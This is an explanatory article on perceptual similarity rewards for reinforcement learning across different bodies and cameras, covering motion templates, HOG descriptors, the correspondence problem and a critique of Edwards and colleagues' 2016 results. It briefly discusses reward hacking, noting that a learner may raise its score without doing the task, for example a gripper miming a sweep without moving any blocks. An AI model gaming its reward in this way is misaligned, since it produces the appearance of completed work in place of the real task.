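# Rewarding an agent for looking like the demonstration: perceptual similarity rewards across bodies and cameras

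## Rewards, demonstrations and the difference between bodies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated figure, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. The rule that computes the reward is hard to write for many tasks that a person can demonstrate in a few seconds. With a perceptual reward, a program instead compares the image from the agent's camera with a picture or video of the task, and gives more reward the closer the resemblance. Most of the method's difficulties arise because the demonstration may come from a different camera and show a different body, often a human one.

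Suppose a camera films a person sweeping three blocks into a marked zone on a table with the side of one hand. A simulated gripper then has to do the same with three simulated blocks. The person is the demonstrator and the gripper is the learner. They differ in embodiment, meaning the shape and joints of the body and the movements it can make. The gripper's half of this example comes from *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), which uses a flat simulated world with three pieces of debris, a pink target zone and agents of several shapes, including a round one with two fingers. The demonstrators were also simulated. A human demonstrator makes the job harder, but this case matters most to people who build robots.

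### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the learner observes a state, which is a description of the situation at that moment. In the sweeping world the state consists of 16 numbers: the position and heading of the agent and, for each piece of debris, its position, its distance from the agent and its distance from the zone. The learner then takes an action, which for the gripper is a push forwards or backwards, a turn, or a movement of the fingers. The world changes, the learner receives a reward, and the next step begins. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting positions to the end, and training may take many thousands of episodes.

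What counts is the reward over the whole episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016) set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in *Perceptual Reward Functions*. At the start of a 111-step episode, about the average length of the gripper demonstrations that Zakka and colleagues collected, a reward on the last step is then worth about a third as much as the same reward on the first. Edwards and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates, for each state and action, the discounted sum of rewards that would follow if the learner took that action and then behaved as well as possible. The learner starts with random actions, the estimates improve with experience, and the policy comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. No one supplies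 the correct action, so the learner has only the reward to distinguish sweeping the blocks into the zone from scattering them across the table.

### Why the number is hard to write

The reward hypothesis, which is a substantive assumption, says that every goal can be expressed as a single number to maximise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) set out to specify the conditions under which it holds. For blocks on a table, the more practical obstacle is measuring the reward. Inside a simulator the reward is a line of code, because the program already holds every coordinate. Zakka and colleagues used the fraction of debris inside the zone at the end of the episode. A camera above a real table provides only pixels, so someone has to write or train a detector for the blocks, locate the edges of the zone, decide whether a block on the line counts, and start again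 when the task changes.

Edwards and colleagues give the example of a robot that folds origami. The designer has to write a new test of correctness for each figure, and it isn't clear which variables the test should use. A person folding from a book just compares the paper with the picture of the finished figure. Their "perceptual reward function" is based on the same kind of comparison. The designer shows "how the completed task should look", and the rule for scoring the resemblance stays the same from task to task. In *Emulation and imitation via perceptual goal specifications*, Edwards (2019) later defended the stronger thesis that visual goals are as straightforward to specify as task-specific rewards, more general, and equally good at getting tasks done. Whether they are equally good depends heavily on how the program measures resemblance, because a learner that can raise the score without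 doing the task may well do so, a failure known as reward hacking.

### Copying the actions instead

If people can show the task, a designer might drop the reward altogether and have the learner copy. Hussein, Gaber and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning*, describe this as learning a mapping between observations and actions from demonstrations. In its plainest form the demonstration is a list of pairs, what the camera showed (o) and what the demonstrator did (a), and training adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

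$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

*From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of this formula and describes it as the usual way to train vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The method needs no trial and error, but it does need the actions taken in the demonstrations.

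*Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways to collect demonstrations. The teacher can move the robot through the task by hand, steer it from a distance with a joystick or virtual-reality headset, or do the task with their own body while the robot's sensors record. When the teacher moves the robot by hand, the robot's sensors log its joint angles and torques, so the recording already fits the body that will repeat the task. Steering from a distance also produces commands the robot can execute. Both methods require a robot on the spot and an operator with some skill. In *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026), three adults demonstrated the same cube task in different ways. Policies trained on recordings of their bare hands, converted to robot actions, succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 45.6% with a desktop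 controller and 12.2% with a virtual-reality set. The gap is wide, although three people are a small sample.

Video of people is also plentiful. The collections that Feng and colleagues list include 3,600 hours of daily life from head-worn cameras, 100,000 hours from factories and 136 million clips from instructional videos. None of it contains an action that a robot could copy. Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2008), in *A survey of robot learning from demonstration*, ask whether the recording captured the teacher's actions and whether the robot could execute the recorded actions. The answer to both is yes for a joystick log and no for the film of the sweeping hand, which shows movement without the commands that produced it and uses a palm that the gripper lacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, add that images cannot fully determine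 forces and contacts. For example, a hand resting on a block can look the same on film as one pressing down hard.

Engineers can reconstruct the missing actions if they record the demonstration with extra sensors, though hardly from an arbitrary internet video. Akash and colleagues record the demonstrator with a head-mounted phone that also measures depth. Their software reconstructs the hand's joints in three dimensions, classifies the grasp as one of six types, and uses a rule for that type to place the two jaws of a gripper. It then checks that the robot can reach the resulting poses, discards demonstrations that fail in more than a fifth of the frames, and renders the scene again with the robot in it. An armband that senses muscle activity is used to estimate grip force. With this system, policies for two different robots succeeded in 88.9% and 87.8% of trials on six laboratory tasks.

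### Inferring the reward

The other approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the video to infer a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, instead of copying the demonstrator. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. A reward transfers to a different body more easily than a policy does, because a gripper cannot use a policy for a human arm, but "the blocks are in the zone" means the same for both. The gripper learns by trial and error which of its own movements and forces earn the reward, so it no longer matters that the video doesn't record the demonstrator's actions. It may even outperform the demonstrator, which Ravichandar and colleagues note is not possible when learning from demonstrations alone.

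Learning from an inferred reward takes a great deal of practice, and the inference itself is ambiguous. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with every demonstration. A method therefore has to assume something about what the reward looks like. Traditional formulations of imitation learning also assume that the demonstrator's actions are recorded, but Zakka and colleagues call these difficult or impossible to obtain when the demonstrator is someone else on film. Perceptual rewards need only the images, and rest on the crude assumption that reward is high where the scene looks like the demonstration, or like the end of it. Human activity videos suit this purpose. *Physical AI* (2026) describes them as capturing motion, contact, changes in objects and the order of events.

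### Which states count as the same

To judge whether the gripper has done what the person did, someone must decide which states of the two bodies count as the same, which is known as the correspondence problem. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, begin with the easy case of two animals of the same species, age and sex, where the left arm of one obviously corresponds to the left arm of the other. Even such similar bodies can be matched in more than one way. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn ask whether an imitator facing a demonstrator who raises her left arm should raise her own left arm or, as in a mirror, her right. When the bodies are less similar, the matches become more abstract. Dolphins imitating human trainers wiggled their pectoral fins to match waving forearms and used their tails to match legs.

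Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also give the problem a mathematical form. Let Φ be the set of pairs (x, y) in which state x of one agent counts as the same as state y of the other, and let Ψ be the set of pairs (s, t) in which action sequence s of one agent counts as the same as action sequence t of the other. The two sets form a correspondence if they fit together:

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t)\in\Psi \ \Rightarrow\ (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi$$

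Here xs is the state the agent reaches by carrying out s from x. The definition means that corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. It pairs whole sequences of actions because one sweep of a hand may match a dozen moves of a gripper. It also allows partial and many-to-many matches because there is no simple one-to-one pairing of actions between arms with different numbers of joints.

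Many correspondences satisfy the condition. To choose among attempts at imitation, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn add an error measure d, which scores how badly the imitator's states and actions match the demonstrator's, and sum it over k stages of the behaviour. The measure can ignore states, so that only actions have to match, or ignore actions, so that only states do. In the second case, setting k = 1 means that only the end result matters. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn illustrate the effect of these choices with chess pieces in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, where a knight tries to imitate a queen. If the queen slides three squares along a rank, the knight can reach the same square in three jumps without touching either square in between. It then matches the queen's end point perfectly but its path poorly.

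A perceptual reward is a choice of d that takes images as input and ignores actions. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a distance between two differently built arms and uses it as the feedback signal for reinforcement learning in simulation. A distance between poses is convenient when both bodies are robots with known joints, but for a person on film only the images are available, and they differ from the gripper's images in appearance, viewpoint, speed and strategy.

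Appearance is the most obvious difference. Even with the blocks in identical places, one image contains skin and a sleeve and the other a pair of drawn fingers, so the count of mismatched pixels stays high when the task is complete. Worse, if the hand still covers part of the zone in the last frame, the count is lower if the gripper covers it too.

The viewpoint, meaning the camera's position, direction and lens, can also differ. A square zone seen from above looks like a lopsided four-sided shape from a camera beside the table. Feng and colleagues describe how robots mostly work with fixed cameras on the head, often with another at the wrist, while most video on the web is filmed from a bystander's position, where fine contacts are hard to see. Head-worn cameras come closer to the robot's view, but they move whenever the wearer's head turns, and the hands can leave the frame entirely.

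People also tend to work faster than robots. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) either had people match the robot's pace during filming or adjusted the speed of the video afterwards. In Zakka and colleagues' simulations, the longest stick took an average of 48 steps to finish the sweeping task, and the gripper took 111. A reward that compares frame 30 of one video with frame 30 of the other penalises the gripper just for being slow.

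But part of that gap comes from differences in strategy, which changing the playback speed cannot fix. The long stick can sweep all three pieces at once, whereas the gripper often has to take them one at a time. In an example from Zakka and colleagues, a person asked to put five pens in a cup will probably scoop them all up together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry each pen separately. Halfway through, the gripper's image shows some pens in the cup and others on the table, a scene that never appears in the human video, although both videos end with all the pens in the cup. Matching every movement would not solve the problem, because some human motions have no feasible counterpart on a robot, as Feng and colleagues point out.

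### The job in order

For the gripper and its three blocks, the work runs as follows.

1. Choose the goal picture, or goal template: the image, motion image or video that stands for the completed task. The last frame of the person's sweep is one candidate and the whole film is another.
2. Write or learn a similarity measure, a function that takes two images or videos and returns how far apart they are for the purpose of the task. Ideally the distance is zero whenever all three blocks lie in the zone, whichever body put them there.
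3. Turn the distance into a reward that rises as the distance falls, and decide whether to pay it at every step or only at the end.
4. Train the learner on that reward, episode after episode, until its policy stops improving.
5. Test the result by counting the blocks in the zone, a check that played no part in the training.

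## Writing a similarity measure by hand

The perceptual reward function that Edwards and colleagues published in 2016 covers the first three steps of this job. It compares two images, the goal template $T_G$ and the agent template $T_A$. The agent template comes from the learner's own camera or simulator and is prepared in the same way as the goal. The program turns each image into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the lists, and converts that distance into a reward of at most 1. Only the goal template and a few settings change between tasks. No part of the measure is learned from data, and in the later dissertation Edwards calls it a "hand-defined similarity metric".

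### Three kinds of goal template

A direct template is a picture of how the whole screen should look at the end. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a pellet off a paddle to knock out bricks. Edwards and colleagues made the goal template for it in a paint program. The template is a plain black screen because a finished game has no bricks left. The learner's screen then serves as $T_A$ without further processing. For the gripper, a direct template could be a simulator image with all three blocks inside the zone. Direct templates work well when the designer knows how everything in view should look. They are awkward for the gripper because the picture has to show the gripper somewhere, and the learner loses reward if it finishes the job but parks the gripper anywhere else.

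A window template shows only the part of the scene that matters. In Flappy Bird the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and the heights of the gaps vary. Edwards and colleagues opened a screenshot, dragged the bird into a gap, and used that portion as the goal. To obtain $T_A$, the program has to find the part of the learner's screen that best fits the window. It does this by template matching, which Huamán, in *Template Matching*, a tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, describes as sliding the small picture over the large one a pixel at a time and scoring the fit at each position. Edwards and colleagues used the position with the highest normalised correlation. One common form of that score is

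$$R=\frac{\sum_i u_i\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

where $u_i$ is the brightness of pixel i in the small picture and $w_i$ is the brightness of the pixel that lies beneath it in the large one. Without the denominator, bright areas win whether they fit or not. Suppose the program is looking for the pair of pixels (1, 2) in the strip (1, 2, 9, 9). The plain sums of products at the three possible positions are 5, 20 and 27, so the search would choose the two bright pixels on the right. After the division the scores are 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95, and the exact match on the left wins. Huamán's example, a search for a face in a photograph, went the same way: the plain correlation scores gave the wrong location and the normalised ones the right one.

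A window for the sweeping task could show just the zone with three blocks in it, so the rest of the table would no longer affect the comparison. The search returns its best candidate even if nothing on the screen resembles the goal, so the program still has to measure how closely that candidate matches the goal.

Both of these templates are still pictures, so they are poor descriptions of a task that consists of a movement, such as a wave. For such tasks, where the path matters as well as the end point, Edwards and colleagues used a motion template, a single grey image that records where movement occurred in a video and how recently. They tested it on a simulated robot face that had to look happy or surprised. One set of goal templates came from videos of human faces, and this was the only one of their three kinds of template that they built from film of a person.

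### How to build a motion template

The program first finds what moved between one frame and the next. It subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, ignores the sign, and sets every pixel to 1 if the difference exceeds a threshold and to 0 if it doesn't. The result is a silhouette, σ. The program then layers the silhouettes into the template μ, updating every pixel p at each step t by the following rule:

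$$\mu_t(p) = \begin{cases} \tau, & \sigma_t(p)=1\\ \mu_{t-1}(p), & \sigma_t(p)=0 \text{ and } \mu_{t-1}(p)\ge\tau-\delta\\ 0, & \text{in all remaining cases} \end{cases}$$

τ is the current time, which increases at each step, and δ is how long a trace of movement stays in the template. A pixel that has just moved takes the current time as its value, a pixel that last moved more than δ ago goes back to black, and all other pixels keep their value. OpenCV's *Motion Templates* page documents a ready-made function for this rule, with τ named "timestamp" and δ named "duration". Debian's sample program *motempl.cpp* performs the whole operation in four calls, which convert the frame to grey, take the absolute difference, apply the threshold and update the history.

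A five-pixel strip is enough to work through the rule by hand. A fingertip one pixel wide, with brightness 180, moves right across a table with brightness 40. The camera takes four frames, which give three silhouettes. The threshold is 50, the template starts black, and τ takes the values 1, 2 and 3.

| τ | Earlier frame | Later frame | Silhouette | Template, δ = 2 | Template, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
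| 1 | 180 40 40 40 40 | 40 180 40 40 40 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 40 180 40 40 40 | 40 40 180 40 40 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 2 2 0 0 | 1 2 2 0 0 |
| 3 | 40 40 180 40 40 | 40 40 40 180 40 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 2 3 3 0 | 0 2 3 3 0 |

Each silhouette has two marked pixels because the brightness changes both where the fingertip was and where it arrives. Changing δ from 2 to 1 affects only the last row. With δ = 2, the cut-off is 3 − 2 = 1, so the program keeps the leftmost pixel, whose value is 1. With δ = 1, the cut-off is 2, so the program clears that pixel.

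If the fingertip moves from right to left over the same four pixels, the template with δ = 2 is 3 3 2 1 0. Brightness rises along the path the silhouette took and is always highest where the movement finished, so one still image shows both the location and the direction of the movement. Davis and Bradski used this property in *Real-time Motion Template Gradients using Intel CVLib* to read the direction of a movement directly from the template.

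The technique comes from research on recognising human movement. Bobick and Davis, in *The Recognition of Human Movement Using Temporal Templates* (2001), start from a video of a person sitting down, so blurred that hardly any single frame contains a recognisable feature, yet viewers identify the movement at once when the video plays. They concluded that a program could recognise movements from the pattern of motion alone, without first working out the body's position. They tried this on 18 aerobics exercises. In their version, a moving pixel gets a fixed maximum value and then fades by 1 per frame. With a maximum of 3, the fingertip strip again ends as 1 2 3 3 0. Davis and Bradski changed to time stamps because a computer's clock runs evenly even when its frame rate varies.

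Bobick and Davis also state two limits that apply to any reward built on their templates. First, the background must stay still, or the program must be able to separate the object's motion from other motion, because a shaking camera makes every edge in the room register as movement. Second, new movement at a pixel overwrites what the template recorded there earlier. If the gripper fetches the blocks one at a time and crosses the same strip of table on every trip, its template mostly records the last crossing.

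Both τ and δ need to be set with some care. For the reward based on human videos, Edwards and colleagues started τ at 0.1, raised it by 0.3 per step, and set δ to (t + 1)/4. For a second reward, whose goal came from the robot face's own movements, they raised τ by 0.4 per step and set δ to (t + 1)/3. In both cases the duration δ grew almost as fast as τ, and an episode lasted only ten steps, so the template kept nearly all of the learner's movement. A short, fixed duration would have kept only the last few steps.

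During training the program starts each episode with an empty list of images, adds the learner's current image after every step, and computes $T_A$ from the whole list. The same camera image can therefore earn different rewards, depending on how the learner got there, and a learner that sees only the current image cannot tell these cases apart. Edwards and colleagues dealt with this by giving the learner's network the motion template as its input. For the two games, where a single frame does not show which way the pellet or bird is moving, they used a running average of the screens,

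$$a_t = (1-\lambda)\,s_t + \lambda\,a_{t-1}$$

with $s_t$ for the current screen and λ = 0.7. Moving objects then leave a fading trail, at no more cost in memory than one image.

### Cropping and rescaling

A person filmed from close up fills more of the picture than a small gripper does, and may appear in a different part of it. Before comparing two templates, the program therefore crops each one to the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its non-black pixels. It finds this rectangle from the pixels' convex hull, but a builder can get the same result from the lowest and highest row and column that contain any of them. The program leaves a completely black image whole. It then resizes one crop to match the other.

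In the fingertip example, cropping removes the black pixel at the end of the strip and leaves 1 2 3 3. The same movement one pixel further to the right would leave the same crop. This helps if the two cameras point in slightly different directions, but it is harmful if the task depends on where the movement happens. For example, a gripper that sweeps the blocks past the zone can produce the same cropped motion template as one that sweeps them into it. Cropping affects direct templates less, because a picture of a full scene usually has non-black pixels out to its borders, which leaves nothing to crop.

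The same operation causes two smaller problems. A single speck of camera noise in a corner enlarges the rectangle, so the silhouette threshold has to be high enough to exclude specks. Rescaling also changes angles if the two rectangles have different proportions, which matters because the next step counts angles. For example, stretching an image to twice its width turns a 45-degree edge into one at about 27 degrees.

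### Histograms of oriented gradients

The program doesn't compare the cropped templates pixel by pixel. It first describes each of them by a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, a descriptor that Edwards and colleagues took from work by Dalal and Triggs (2005) on detecting people in photographs. A gradient is the change in brightness around a pixel. With I(x, y) for the brightness, a usual way to compute it is

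$$g_x = I(x+1,y)-I(x-1,y), \qquad g_y = I(x,y+1)-I(x,y-1)$$

$$m=\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}, \qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{g_y}{g_x}$$

The magnitude m is large at sharp edges and zero in areas of even brightness. The angle θ is the direction in which the brightness changes, so a vertical edge has an angle of 0 degrees and a horizontal edge 90 degrees.

The program next divides the image into square cells. In each cell, it adds every pixel's magnitude to one of a few bins according to the pixel's angle, for example bins at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The four totals, scaled here to add up to 1, form a histogram that summarises which way the edges in that cell run. The program then joins the histograms from all the cells into one long list. Edwards and colleagues write H(T) for the complete operation, from cropping to the finished list.

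Inside the swept region of a motion template, brightness rises along the direction of movement, so the angles in the HOG descriptor show which way things moved. At the region's border, where grey jumps to black, the angles show the outline. HOG counts both kinds of angle, but Davis and Bradski, who also made histograms of orientations from motion templates, left out the outer border because the jump there doesn't reliably indicate the direction of movement.

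Another drawback of bins that cover only 180 degrees is that they put a rise in brightness to the right and a rise to the left into the same bin. If a single cell covers the whole strip, the strips 1 2 3 3 and 3 3 2 1 have the same histogram, even though they come from opposite movements. A designer who needs to distinguish a sweep towards the zone from a sweep away from it should spread the bins over the full 360 degrees.

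### From distance to reward

The similarity measure is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists:

$$D(T_A,T_G)=\lVert H(T_A)-H(T_G)\rVert$$

The reward is

$$F(T_A,T_G)=\frac{1}{e^{D(T_A,T_G)}}=e^{-D(T_A,T_G)}$$

Take the smallest possible case, with one cell and four bins. The learner's histogram is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and the goal's is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). If these come from motion templates, both movements are mainly sideways, but the goal has more of a diagonal component. The differences are 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0, so

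$$D=\sqrt{0.2^2+(-0.2)^2}=\sqrt{0.08}\approx 0.28, \qquad F=e^{-0.28}\approx 0.75$$

If the learner moves a little more diagonally and its histogram becomes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0), the distance falls to 0.14 and the reward rises to 0.87. A learner that moves along the other diagonal, with a histogram of (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), is at a distance of 1.02 and gets a reward of 0.36. An exact match gives D = 0 and F = 1. The black goal for Breakout has no edges, so its list contains only zeros and the distance is the length of the learner's own list, which shrinks as the bricks disappear.

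Edwards and colleagues chose the exponential because a plain 1/D would divide by zero at a perfect match, and because the exponential separates the rewards for similar distances. It separates them only near the goal, since the curve is almost flat at large distances. The reward also never reaches zero, so the learner earns something at every step even when it does everything wrong, and this affects its behavior.

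The main setting left to choose is the cell size. Edwards and colleagues set it as a fraction of the cropped region's height, h: 0.03h for the direct template in Breakout, 0.1h for the window in Flappy Bird and 0.05h for the motion templates. A square region 200 pixels high would then have about 1,100 cells 6 pixels wide, 100 cells 20 pixels wide or 400 cells 10 pixels wide, respectively. Small cells record precisely where an edge lies, which is necessary when the screen is full of small bricks. Large cells are less sensitive to small shifts, because an edge that moves by a few pixels usually stays in its cell and leaves the histogram almost unchanged. They also take less time to compute, which matters when the program scores every step of every episode.

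The number of cells also affects the reward, because squared differences add up over the cells. If every cell is off by 0.28, as in the toy case, 100 cells give a distance of 2.8 and a reward of 0.06, while 400 cells give 5.7 and 0.0035. The reward is 17 times smaller with the finer grid, even though the learner's movement is no worse. Unless the program scales the complete list to a fixed length, a builder who changes the cell size should also divide the distance by the square root of the number of cells, which gives 0.28 in both cases.

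### Why a human video can serve as the goal

The silhouette step of the motion template removes most of the difference in appearance between a hand and a gripper. Suppose a simulated finger of brightness 90 makes the same movement as the fingertip in the example, over a background of brightness 10. The differences between frames are 80 rather than 140, but both exceed the threshold of 50, so the silhouettes and the motion templates are identical. The reward is therefore 1, although no pixel has the same brightness in the two videos. The template keeps where things moved and in which order, which a human and a robot can have in common. Edwards and colleagues suggest that even a video of an animal or a cartoon character might serve as the demonstration for some learners.

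They also write that the HOG descriptor has no information about colour or texture. That is nearly true for motion templates but too strong for ordinary pictures, where a striped sleeve produces a row of sharp edges that HOG counts. A direct or window template therefore works best when it comes from the learner's own environment, as both of their game templates did, and a film of a person should be converted to a motion template first.

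The shape of the moving body still affects the result after the whole procedure. A palm leaves a broad band in the template and a thin finger leaves a narrow one, and rescaling evens this out only if the two movements also have similar proportions. The template also doesn't distinguish the body from the objects. It combines the movement of the hand and the blocks in one grey image, so a gripper that mimes the sweep without touching any blocks can match much of it.

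### Earlier and later relatives

Robots followed goal images long before anyone used them as rewards. In visual servoing, a controller steers a robot by the difference between what the camera sees and what it should see. Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, write this error as e = s − s\*, where s holds the current image features, such as the positions of the four corners of a square, and s\* holds the desired ones. The controller then sets the camera's velocity to

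$$v = -\lambda\,\widehat{L^{+}}\,(s-s^*)$$

Here λ sets the speed, and $\widehat{L^{+}}$ is an estimate of how the camera must move to produce a given change in the features. For image points, this estimate depends on their distance from the camera. With it, the robot can head for the goal without trial and error. A reinforcement learner doesn't need this estimate, but it needs thousands of episodes as a result. Servoing on corner points also requires the current image and the goal image to show the same corners, and a hand and a gripper don't share corners. *Discriminative Learning based Visual Servoing across Object Instances* addresses a milder form of this problem, in which objects of one category differ in look and shape. It also replaces geometrical features with a modified version of HOG.

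The closest predecessor replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) trained a network to compress each camera image into the positions of a few points, which tended to settle on the objects that moved. They penalized the distance between the current points and those in a picture of the finished task, along with the distance of the robot's hand from a target position. A PR2 robot learned to push a Lego block to within 0.9 cm of its target on average, against 4.6 cm for a controller without vision. Edwards and colleagues name two differences from their own work. They wanted a reward for algorithms that estimate the value of actions, whereas Finn and colleagues searched for a policy directly. They also wanted to allow goal pictures from sources other than the robot's own camera, and points learned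 from the robot's images might not correspond to anything in those pictures.

Edwards and colleagues concede that writing features by hand runs against the trend in reinforcement learning, where deep networks had just removed the need for hand-made input features, and that each task still needs several settings. They respond that cell sizes and durations are like any other training parameters, and that the designer no longer needs access to the task's internal variables. That makes the extra work worthwhile on a real table, but it saves much less work in a simulator. In *Transferring Agent Behaviors from Videos via Motion GANs*, Edwards and Isbell (2017) described the 2016 features as hand-crafted. They trained a network to draw a plausible motion template from a single still image, so that the goal would no longer require a video of the task, but left training a learner on those goals to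 future work.

Hand-written measures are still in use in 2026, mostly where both images come from the same source. *SVoT* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve spatial reasoning, compares patches of a predicted image with the correct image using a fixed weighted sum of agreement in coarse structure (0.4), overlap of edges (0.3) and correlation of colours (0.3). Colour is useful here because a correct prediction should have the same colours as the correct image. *Hierarchical Process Reward Models are Symbolic Vision Learners* (2025) scores reconstructed diagrams by combining a hand-written index of structural similarity with features from a trained network. Standard training on those scores collapsed because the rewards for competing reconstructions were too similar, and adding noise to the reconstructed images before scoring them fixed this.

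## What the hand-written measure achieved and what it assumes

Edwards and colleagues tested their measure on two video games and a simulated robot face. For each task they also trained a learner on an ordinary reward, computed from the program's internal variables. They wanted to show that the perceptual reward leads to behaviour at least as good as the ordinary reward does, and made no claim about which reward leads to faster learning. After every 100 episodes they evaluated the learner's current policy without random exploration.

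| Task | Goal template | Actions | Episodes | Steps per episode | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Black screen | 3 | 60,000 | At most 100 | 1 for each brick hit |
| Flappy Bird | Picture of the bird between two pipes | 2 | 8,500 | At most 5,000 | 1 between pipes, 0.1 per step, −1 for a crash |
| Robot face | Motion template from the robot or from human videos | 13 | 10,000 | 10 | Based on the distance to the points of a target face |

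### The two games

In Breakout, the learner whose goal was a black screen reached a score close to the maximum. The learner that earned a point per brick started well and then got worse, probably because its learning rate needed tuning, as Edwards and colleagues admit. So the black screen was enough to learn the game from, but the comparison doesn't show that it works better than rewarding each brick. In Flappy Bird, the perceptual reward also led to a higher score than the ordinary one.

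Both results have another possible explanation. The perceptual reward never falls to zero, so an agent collects more of it the longer it stays in the game. Suppose one bird matches the goal perfectly for a single step, receives 1 and crashes, while another never comes close to the goal and receives 0.1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, the second bird has the higher total after 11 steps, and that total approaches 10 if it keeps flying. In Flappy Bird, staying alive means passing between the pipes, which is the task itself. In Breakout, a player who keeps the pellet in play will hit bricks sooner or later. An agent given 1 per step and no goal picture might therefore have learned both games fairly well, and Edwards and colleagues report no such control.

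They recognized the problem. To check that the similarity measure was contributing, they played each game themselves and picked out the screens with the highest and lowest rewards. These looked right to them, which is some evidence that the measure ranks screens sensibly at the extremes. It is little evidence about the many screens in between, and it doesn't show how much of the learning came from survival. They also capped the length of every episode, partly because a learner with an endless supply of reward might never finish, and left that problem to future work.

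### The robot face

The third test avoids this difficulty because every episode lasted ten steps whatever the learner did. Edwards and colleagues used a simulation of Kobian, a two-legged humanoid robot with an expressive head. Kishi, Endo and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Head for Bipedal Humanoid Robot*, asked cartoonists for computer drawings of representative expressions and designed the head, which has 24 degrees of freedom, to reproduce them. In the simulation, 24 movable points make up the eyebrows and mouth, and each action moves some combination of them. The learner could also do nothing, which left the face and its motion template unchanged, so it could stop when it had finished the expression.

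The learner's task was to make a simulated face look happy or surprised. For one reward, Edwards and colleagues made the expressions in the simulator and turned that motion into the goal template. The learner trained with this reward converged to the correct face for both expressions, as did a learner trained with the ordinary reward. So the measure works when the demonstration comes from the learner's own body and camera.

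The other reward used goal templates from human faces in the Cohn-Kanade videos. With this reward, the policy for surprise converged. The policy for happiness did not, although it seemed to be settling on a particular set of actions. Because convergence alone doesn't show that the learner is making the right face, Edwards and colleagues also looked at the faces. The happy face had a slightly open mouth, stretched sideways. The surprised face had raised eyebrows and a mouth stretched vertically. They judged both to be characteristic of the expression and similar to the faces produced with the other rewards.

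No outside viewers rated the faces, though such a test was feasible. In *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) had groups of 10 to 17 people classify unposed smiles from the same recording sessions. A panel that saw the robot's faces without knowing the intended emotion would have given a firmer answer.

The remaining evidence is the distance between each learner's motion template and the human goal template, which Edwards and colleagues measured over the course of training. It fell for all three rewards. For the learner with the human goal, this shows little more than that training worked, since its reward rises exactly when that distance falls. The result is more informative for the other two learners, which never received the human template. As they got better at Kobian's own version of the expression, they also came closer to the human version. The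 evidence would be stronger if it also showed that a surprised Kobian ends up nearer to the surprised human than to the happy one.

The human videos also suited the method unusually well. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database*, the subjects sat directly in front of a camera, and each sequence runs from a neutral or nearly neutral face to the target expression. A second camera filmed from 30 degrees to the side, but the institute offered only the frontal footage. The person in each clip has eyebrows above a mouth, like Kobian, and makes a single movement against a still background. Even so, the human-based reward had its own settings of τ and δ. Edwards and colleagues don't say how they found these values or how sensitive the results are to them, so a builder with a new demonstrator would probably have to tune them again.

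### What the measure tolerates

Some differences between demonstrator and learner do little harm. Cropping and rescaling remove differences in position and overall size. The HOG descriptor also tolerates small rotations. With four bins, each 45 degrees wide, an edge at the middle of a bin can turn by up to 22 degrees and stay in the same bin. Using more bins makes the measure more precise but less tolerant of rotation.

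A steady difference in speed does little damage either. If the fingertip on the five-pixel strip pauses for one frame after each move, its template becomes 1 3 5 5 0 instead of 1 2 3 3 0. The brightness climbs more steeply but in the same direction, so a histogram scaled to add up to 1 stays the same within the strip, provided δ is long enough to keep the whole movement. Bobick and Davis's recognition system handled speed explicitly by trying several durations and dividing each template by its duration.

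### Where it breaks

All this tolerance presupposes that the two cameras see the movement from about the same direction. Take the toy histograms again, with the learner at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and the goal at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), which gave a distance of 0.28 and a reward of 0.75. Now someone remounts the learner's overhead camera a quarter turn round. A sideways sweep appears vertical in the picture, every angle shifts by 90 degrees, and the learner's histogram becomes (0.1, 0, 0.8, 0.1). The differences from the goal are −0.5, −0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, so

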